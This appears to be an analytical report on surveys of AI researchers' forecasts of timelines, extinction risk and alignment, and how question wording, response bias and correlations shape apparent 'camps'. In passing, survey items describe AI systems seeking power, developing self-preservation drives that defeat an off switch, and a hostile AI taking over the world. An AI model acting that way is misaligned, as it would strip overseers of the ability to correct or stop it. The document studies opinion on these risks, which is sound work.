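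Some groups of respondents were both more hopeful and more fearful than others. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia gave a median probability of 15% to extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% for those who studied in North America. On separate questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the medians were 10% and 5%. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave higher medians than those who had thought little about them, for both extremely good outcomes (15% against 10%) and extinction or disempowerment (9% against 5%).

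### Three ways to ask about extinction

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. In the simplest version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A second version added "within the next 100 years". Its median was also 5%, and its mean was 14.4%.

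The third version asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The answers are inconsistent as a group, though no individual contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

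Counting everyone who answered 10% or more as a pessimist would put the share of pessimists at 47% with the plain wording, 41% with the time limit and 51% with the mention of control. Those differences are modest compared with the changes in the timelines.

### How wording moves a timeline

The 2023 survey is still a good experiment on how wording affects answers, although its timelines are no longer the newest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes timelines that experts gave in April and May 2026.

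The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

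Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

The forecasts also depended on the answer format. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. For the question about tasks, a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

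*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answer to four versions of nearly the same question, and the range containing the middle 70% of answers.

| Version | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every task: years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Every task: chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |
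| Every occupation: years until a 50% chance | 70 years | 20 to 200 years |
| Every occupation: chance within 50 years | 10% | 0% to 60% |

Suppose an analyst defines a capability skeptic as someone who thinks AI will probably not match people at all work within 50 years. By that definition, at most about 15% of respondents who saw the first version of the question would be skeptics, compared with well over half of those who saw the last version. The respondents came from the same pool and were randomly assigned a version. Readers therefore need to know what question a researcher was answering before they can tell whether a forecast of human-level AI in 2045 or 2095 makes that researcher a believer or a skeptic.

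The wide ranges in the right-hand column show that people who answered the same question still differed by decades, so wording isn't the only source of disagreement. When Adamczewski pooled all the versions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

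The wording of the question even affected whether respondents seemed to form two camps. On the occupations question, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Adamczewski calls this extreme polarization, and it looks like a field split into believers and skeptics. Answers to the tasks question showed no such split at any date.

The split on occupations could also arise without two camps. Suppose ten researchers are each almost certain of a date, and their dates are spread evenly from 2050 to 2140. If asked for the probability by 2095, five would say nearly 100% and five nearly zero, even though their dates don't form two groups. To find camps, an analyst would have to look for clusters in the dates.

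Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported a date for the full automation of tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. A reader of that literature would think the field expects full automation much sooner than many of its members said when asked about occupations.

### Takeoff speed and alignment

Answers about takeoff speed hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, about 300 respondents assessed the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Among other respondents, the median chance of an explosive improvement in technology was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. These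 are only medians, but they suggest that a typical respondent belonged to neither the "fast takeoff" nor the "slow takeoff" camp.

On alignment, respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will do exactly what it is asked, even when that isn't what people really want. Most thought this pointed to a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now. So someone can accept much of the pessimists' case about alignment without sharing their urgency.

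Respondents also did not accept all of that case. They judged how likely it was that some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power, which is the behavior at the center of Carlsmith's argument for existential risk. Another trait was finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, which 82% thought likely or very likely.

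### What researchers think their colleagues believe

AI researchers may misjudge where their own field stands. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Their forecasts ranged over decades, so many of those who thought they were close to the typical view can't have been close to one another.

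In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own views and for their predictions of how others would answer (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). In their largest errors, respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) could solve real-world problems, and how many thought benchmarks were useful. They underestimated support for linguistic structure, for building prior assumptions into models, and for drawing on other sciences.

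In 2022, researchers thought their field was more enthusiastic about scaling than it was. A journalist who asked one researcher what the others thought could have greatly overestimated the number of enthusiasts. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, and opinions about scaling may have changed a lot since.

Michael and colleagues did find some nearly even splits, including on whether language models understand language and on the importance of AGI. Two opposing camps would split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, but so might a single group of undecided people who had to pick a side. Agreement can also hide differences. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but one of them might take "plausibly" to mean a 2% chance and another a 60% chance.

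The scaling question came up again in a 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a view about method, and doesn't by itself make someone a capability skeptic. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a better approach by 2030 could give the same answer as one who expects no such invention this century.

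### Disagreement among the worried

People whom the press would call pessimists disagree about what they fear. In August 2020, 75 researchers answered an online survey sent to 135 people at organizations that work on AI safety and governance and to some independent researchers. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that the catastrophe had happened in each of several ways:

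- one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world;
- many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- AI makes a war between people far worse;
- somebody misuses AI on purpose.

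The medians for these five were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But respondents did not all think the five were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' confidence in their own figures was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

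The disagreement matters for policy, since a treaty that prevents war might do nothing to stop a single system from taking over. The survey didn't measure how likely these researchers thought a catastrophe was, because they had to assume one. It is also six years old, and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for the hostile takeover since joining the field.

A smaller survey from February 2026 provides the missing estimate for a similar group. It covered people due to attend a summit of leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, much higher than the figures for AI researchers in general. But at least half of the group thought humanity was at least three times as likely to avoid such an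 outcome as to suffer it, so many of them aren't pessimists if the word means people who expect catastrophe.

### Who answers

A survey can misrepresent its field if people with certain views are more likely to reply. A commenter called lilly on Grace's 2024 post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. The response rate was 15%, so many such researchers could be missing from the results.

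To see how strong the response bias would have to be, suppose that only 19% of all the researchers contacted put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, half the 38% in the survey. With an overall response rate of 15%, the survey would still produce the 38% figure if 30% of the worried researchers replied and only 11.5% of the others did. A difference of that size isn't absurd. It could arise if worried researchers were somewhat more interested in the subject, even without a campaign to get them to reply.

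AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. The most persuasive reply relies on respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so activists can't be the reason the median is that high. The matching medians are weaker evidence that activists didn't raise the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more, since two groups can have the same median and very different numbers of people with high estimates. They also don't rule out that people who find the whole subject tedious ignored the email.

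According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, though seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and because they gave higher risk estimates, their underrepresentation would have made the results look slightly too reassuring.

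A larger sample doesn't by itself remove the bias from a low response rate. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London was 53% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, or about 4,250 respondents, but its response rate was 4%. AI Impacts adds that the survey doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure that bias. This criticism comes from the leader of a competing survey, but the response rates are easy to compare.

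An extreme case of self-selection shows how much survey results can depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event on AI risk whose audience answered an adapted version of the plain extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Small differences in wording and answer format, and the more than two years between the surveys, may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on existential risk and so was not a representative sample.

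### What an answer of 5% means

A median of 5% might mean less than it seems to, because few people have practice distinguishing small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates who gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

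AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made an error on that scale. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and 50% would be an odd way to express a tiny chance. People who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher estimates, though more thought should have lowered the estimates if they were too high. The lightning examples may also have lowered the other group's answers, so the smaller number isn't necessarily more accurate.

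These are good reasons to think that respondents who wrote 5% didn't mean one in a million, but they don't show that respondents could tell 3% from 7%. Someone with a vague sense of "small but real" might write 2%, 5% or 10% on different days. That is a problem for any count that uses 5% as its cutoff, including the share of worried optimists.

### Whether one person's answers go together

Researchers form camps only if their views on one question correlate with their views on others, and medians can't show whether they do. If three researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and their estimates of P(doom) are 1%, 5% and 30%, the medians are 2040 and 5% no matter who gave which estimate. The researcher who expects AGI in 2030 could be the one at 30%, which would fit the usual picture of a doomer, or the one at 1%.

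The overlap between hope and fear avoids this problem because each person gave a probability for every outcome in a single question. Totals from separate questions can sometimes prove that an overlap exists. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 65% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progress continued at its current speed or went faster. Those shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of researchers must hold both views, provided that the people who answered each question represent the same population. These researchers are neither accelerationists who dismiss safety nor pessimists who want to slow down.

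Fifty-five percent of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By the same arithmetic, at least one respondent in eight must have done both. They may have thought that the public worries about the wrong dangers, or about the right ones for bad reasons. In an interview, such a person could sound like a risk skeptic or a pessimist, depending on which question came first.

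Survey totals seldom show whether people who give one answer also tend to give another. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents, so only about 180 people would have answered both the tasks version of the timeline question and the question about whether AI research would accelerate itself. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could check whether respondents with early timelines also tend to expect a fast takeoff or give high estimates of extinction risk. Field used a much smaller survey, of 111 people, to try to explain why experts disagree.

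## A survey that finds two camps

The best survey evidence for real camps comes from Field, who asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this perspective "AI as a controllable tool". The other perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

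This is close to what we would expect from the labels. Respondents' views on whether people can control AI correlated with what they wanted done about it. Those who wanted AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. Most of the correlations between statements are unlikely to be due to chance. The nine statements form 36 pairs, and if the answers were unrelated, typically fewer than one pair would correlate as strongly as Field required.

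Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

The safety group is very small. Its 9.3% share matches 8 people out of 86, but no whole number of people out of 111. The group's average ratings are all multiples of 1/7 (1.29 is 9/7 rounded, for example), so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements. The other averages fit 55 academics and 14 people in industry.

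### Gates's interviews and the nine statements

The statements came from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* reports that Gates recruited by cold email and paid researchers for interviews of 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. The emails didn't mention AI safety, which should have helped avoid attracting only worried people. But Gates recalled that the response rate was very low and biased the sample toward "friendly" researchers.

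Gates put two arguments to the interviewees: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Fifty-five people accepted each argument at some point, while 40 didn't accept the first and 36 didn't accept the second. Those who accepted both were quite likely to expect AGI. Most of those who rejected at least one also expected it, so the risk skeptics in this group were usually not capability skeptics.

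Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. A reporter could have quoted any of the nine as a firm capability skeptic.

Field took 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the top nine into statements, some worded in favor of concern. Field grouped them using a taxonomy by Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is above 99%. A later catalogue, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), classifies objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Field's wording is more neutral, but a questionnaire built from objections to one position tends to sort people by whether they accept that position.

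The statements also leave out much of the disagreement. They touch on timelines and alignment difficulty, and a separate question covers preferred policy, but none of the statements is about takeoff speed, diffusion or how well society will respond. Two people who both think AI is a controllable tool could disagree about whether it will transform the economy in five years or fifty and still be in the same cluster.

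Some of the links would appear even if researchers weren't split between two worldviews. A person who thinks future AIs will have no drives of their own can hardly expect them to develop a drive for self-preservation, so answers to those two statements should correlate in any group that reads them carefully. The same goes for "catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

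### How strong the links are

Field drew the clusters as a network, with a line between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation in one answer that the other explains. At a correlation of 0.25, that share is about 6%.

The prediction test from the first section also shows how weak such a link can be. Suppose views on two questions follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25. Someone who knows which half of the field a researcher falls in on one question could guess the right half on the other about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the guess would be right about 67 times. The threshold is a minimum, and some links are stronger, but a line in the network doesn't mean that people who hold one belief nearly always hold the other.

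The totals show that many people accept beliefs from both clusters. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and hears colleagues say 50% could think that the risk is exaggerated but still deserves attention.

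The network also groups beliefs rather than people, so it can't show whether respondents form two camps or are spread along a smooth scale from "tool" to "agent". To find camps, an analyst would have to look for groups of people with similar answers across the whole questionnaire.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts people rather than statements, dividing a large national sample of Americans from 2024 into four groups: "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%). None is purely positive about AI. The most alarmed group held intermediate views of AI driving, while the Moderate Skeptics were only moderately concerned about AI but very skeptical of its driving. The public may differ greatly from researchers, but these results show that the people who fear AI most are not necessarily those who most doubt its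 abilities.

### What safety researchers and academics disagree about

If the clusters were camps with safety researchers on one side, those researchers should differ from other experts on most of the statements. The table gives safety researchers' and academics' average agreement with each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the widest gaps first.

| Statement | All respondents who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
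|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
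| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.15 |

Academics and safety researchers are far apart on the off switch and on whether existing methods can lead to AGI. But two of the three smallest gaps are on the statements closest to the clusters' names, which are about tools without goals and emerging drives. On average, academics leaned slightly toward agreeing that AIs will try to preserve themselves, but they were much less sure than the safety researchers that this would defeat an off switch. This disagreement is more about whether people could contain such a system than about what kind of thing AI is.

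The safety researchers, whom the press would probably call pessimists, were also the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI. Industry respondents were the least confident, with an average of 2.29, and the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57). The survey is from before 2026, and answers about existing methods may well have changed since.

The small gaps are hard to interpret because there were only seven safety researchers. If one of them had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "agree", the group's average would have fallen by 0.43, more than the gap on self-preservation. The gap on the off switch is more reliable because none of the seven agreed with that statement. Their answers averaged 1.29 and so added up to 9, and a single "agree" would have brought the total to at least 10.

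People within each profession also disagree a great deal. The three professions differ most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but even there, differences between them account for only about a fifth of the variance. That share is about the same as in the second invented example in the first section, where the camps overlapped heavily. It would be larger if the sample had included more safety researchers.

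### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more worried?

Field also asked how well respondents knew the term "AI alignment problem" and three more specialized terms from AI safety:

- *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people;
- *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goal;
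- *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

The least concerned respondents knew the terms least well. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers account for some of that difference. About 26 people knew the term that well, so 15% is about four of them. If the seven safety researchers were all among the 26, four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which would have been too weak to appear as a line in Field's network.

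The abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as only 21%, but according to the body of the paper, that is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. A table lists the remaining 63% as having never heard of the term or having only heard of it.

Many of the researchers were also unfamiliar with machine learning terms unrelated to safety. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Few people would conclude from this that they don't understand machine learning.

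Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy more bluntly blame the lack of urgency on "a lack of education". If this is right, teaching people the arguments should make them more concerned. Field tried a small version of this by giving each respondent a short text chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Field takes the lack of change as a sign that the respondents' worldviews are robust, which doesn't fit well with the idea that those worldviews rest on missing information.

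A longer exposure did change minds at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the study's two authors, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and then heard a moderator raise counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. But if familiarity reliably produced concern, people who already knew the arguments well should have arrived significantly more worried than the newcomers, and they didn't. The comparison is imperfect because newcomers who found the topic silly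 probably didn't attend.

Causation could also run the other way. Someone who finds the idea of a dangerous AI absurd has little reason to read about it, while someone frightened by it may read for months. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates of extinction risk among people who had thought more about the subject, and that result is ambiguous in the same way.

A third possibility is that knowing the terms mostly reflects membership in a particular community. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004, and people are much more likely to meet the phrase at a safety fellowship than in a computer vision lab. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed with a central prediction of the idea, that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. At least 14% of respondents therefore accepted much of the idea without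 really knowing its name.

Gates's interviews support this. Only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Among those who hadn't, 30 people (just over half) accepted the argument that systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who had. Many people who had never heard of alignment needed only a clear explanation from an interviewer to agree.

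All three explanations could be partly true. The evidence for the third is the most direct, because it separates knowing an idea from knowing what safety researchers call it. A better test of the first would be to randomly assign researchers to a weeks-long course on AI safety that includes the best skeptical replies, then ask about their views again a year later. One might also ask whether worried people would worry less if they learned more about present-day systems, since Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning.

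### Interviews about automating AI research

A newer study with the same lead author found a different divide. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about AI systems that do AI research and the possibility that such systems would improve themselves faster and faster. Seven interviewees worked at the companies building the most capable models, four had left such companies, nine were in academia and five were elsewhere.

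Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of coming up with truly original ideas. The company researchers also said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that people in academia who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

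This division differs from the one between "tool" and "agent". In the earlier survey, people in industry were somewhat more dismissive of catastrophic risk than academics were. But "industry" there could mean any engineer or researcher in AI, while the group singled out in the interviews works at a handful of companies. Field and colleagues say that the differences they found go beyond "optimism versus pessimism" and include how people weigh evidence and what incentives they face. Interviewees offered unflattering explanations for both sides, saying that academic culture rewards criticism and that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

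Affiliation didn't determine everyone's view. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a researcher at a leading company rejected the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected something much more gradual.

Many interviewees who doubted an explosion were also worried about automating AI research. Of the 25 interviewees, 16 expressed some skepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 must have done both. Calling them either "skeptics" or "pessimists" would leave out one of these views.

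The 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field, though. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects. Those who agreed to talk may have been the most interested. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts.

Even people who shared the concern disagreed about policy. Interviewees were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. One researcher who had left a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others thought any line precise enough to enforce would miss the danger it was meant to catch. Almost all interviewees favored more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their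 own research.

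## Repeated forecasts from a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 to address two problems with surveys. A one-time survey can't show whether researchers change their minds, and surveys about the distant future seldom include rules for deciding who was right. About once a month, LEAP sends the same people five or six questions, most with written criteria for judging the answers later.

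*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three survey rounds, or "waves". The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

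The surveys take a lot of work, and only about 7% of the experts on the institute's lists completed one. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights of both groups, and the results hardly changed. But weighting corrects only for measured traits, so if the economists who replied were more impressed by AI than those who didn't, the adjustment would not correct for this.

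### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

On many questions, each expert gives three figures. The middle one is the expert's median, meaning the expert thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below it. The expert also thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below the lowest figure and a 25% chance that it will be above the highest. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the panel's median answers for the three figures were 9%, 18% and 28%.

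Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's figures, then mix all the curves into one "pooled" distribution. Drawing a number from it is like picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's curve. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the spread of the pooled distribution into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

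The total variance in a panel's forecasts has two parts, each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Suppose a panel has two experts. One has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Their own variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is therefore 225, of which uncertainty accounts for 56% and disagreement for 44%.

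In the real data, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation across all questions of this kind, and uncertainty for the other 49%. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variation on the question about work hours in 2030, and 59% on the question about the share of that year's new-drug revenue that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

Labels like "optimist" and "skeptic" could explain only the disagreement between experts. Even a label that predicted every expert's mean forecast exactly would leave about half of the variation unexplained, because that half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. The 51% figure also doesn't show whether the experts who disagree fall into camps.

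The shares are estimates. The three figures don't cover an expert's most extreme expectations, so those come from the fitted curves. Overconfident people also give ranges that are too narrow, which makes the uncertainty share look smaller. That could be one reason why it was only 37% among the public.

### Professions and superforecasters

If researchers' views followed their jobs, the four professions would give different forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts whose answers clearly indicate faster or slower progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess isn't strong evidence of a real difference, because many of the 68 forecasts are different dates or percentiles for the same question, so unusual answers to one question could produce several significant results.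 Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result "raises questions about popular narratives" in which economists are skeptical of AI progress and people at AI companies are optimistic about it.

The comparison could still miss real but modest differences because the groups are small. "Industry" is also a broad category, and only 20 of the 76 people in it worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Field and colleagues' interviews suggested a divide between academics and researchers at the companies that build the most capable models. That divide would be hard to detect here because most of the industry group works elsewhere.

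Superforecasters differed from experts more often. They expected less progress on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, with no clear difference on the rest. The median superforecaster thought self-driving cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. A reporter who heard only one of these comparisons would call the superforecasters capability skeptics if it was about ride-hailing and believers if it was about drugs.

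Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time. Participants rated how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. This cut the gap between the groups by about half. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

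By then, superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts on some questions. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

### Hope and worry in one panel

In the same wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public said AI will have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI will make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it will make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% of them expected both changes.

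Experts also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

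The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public was less hopeful about AI than the experts but also thought a disaster of this size less likely, so its place relative to the experts on a single scale from optimist to pessimist would depend on the question.

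A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, so someone could be almost certain of a major harm event and still be skeptical about extinction risk. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

The institute also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers to this question depended on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

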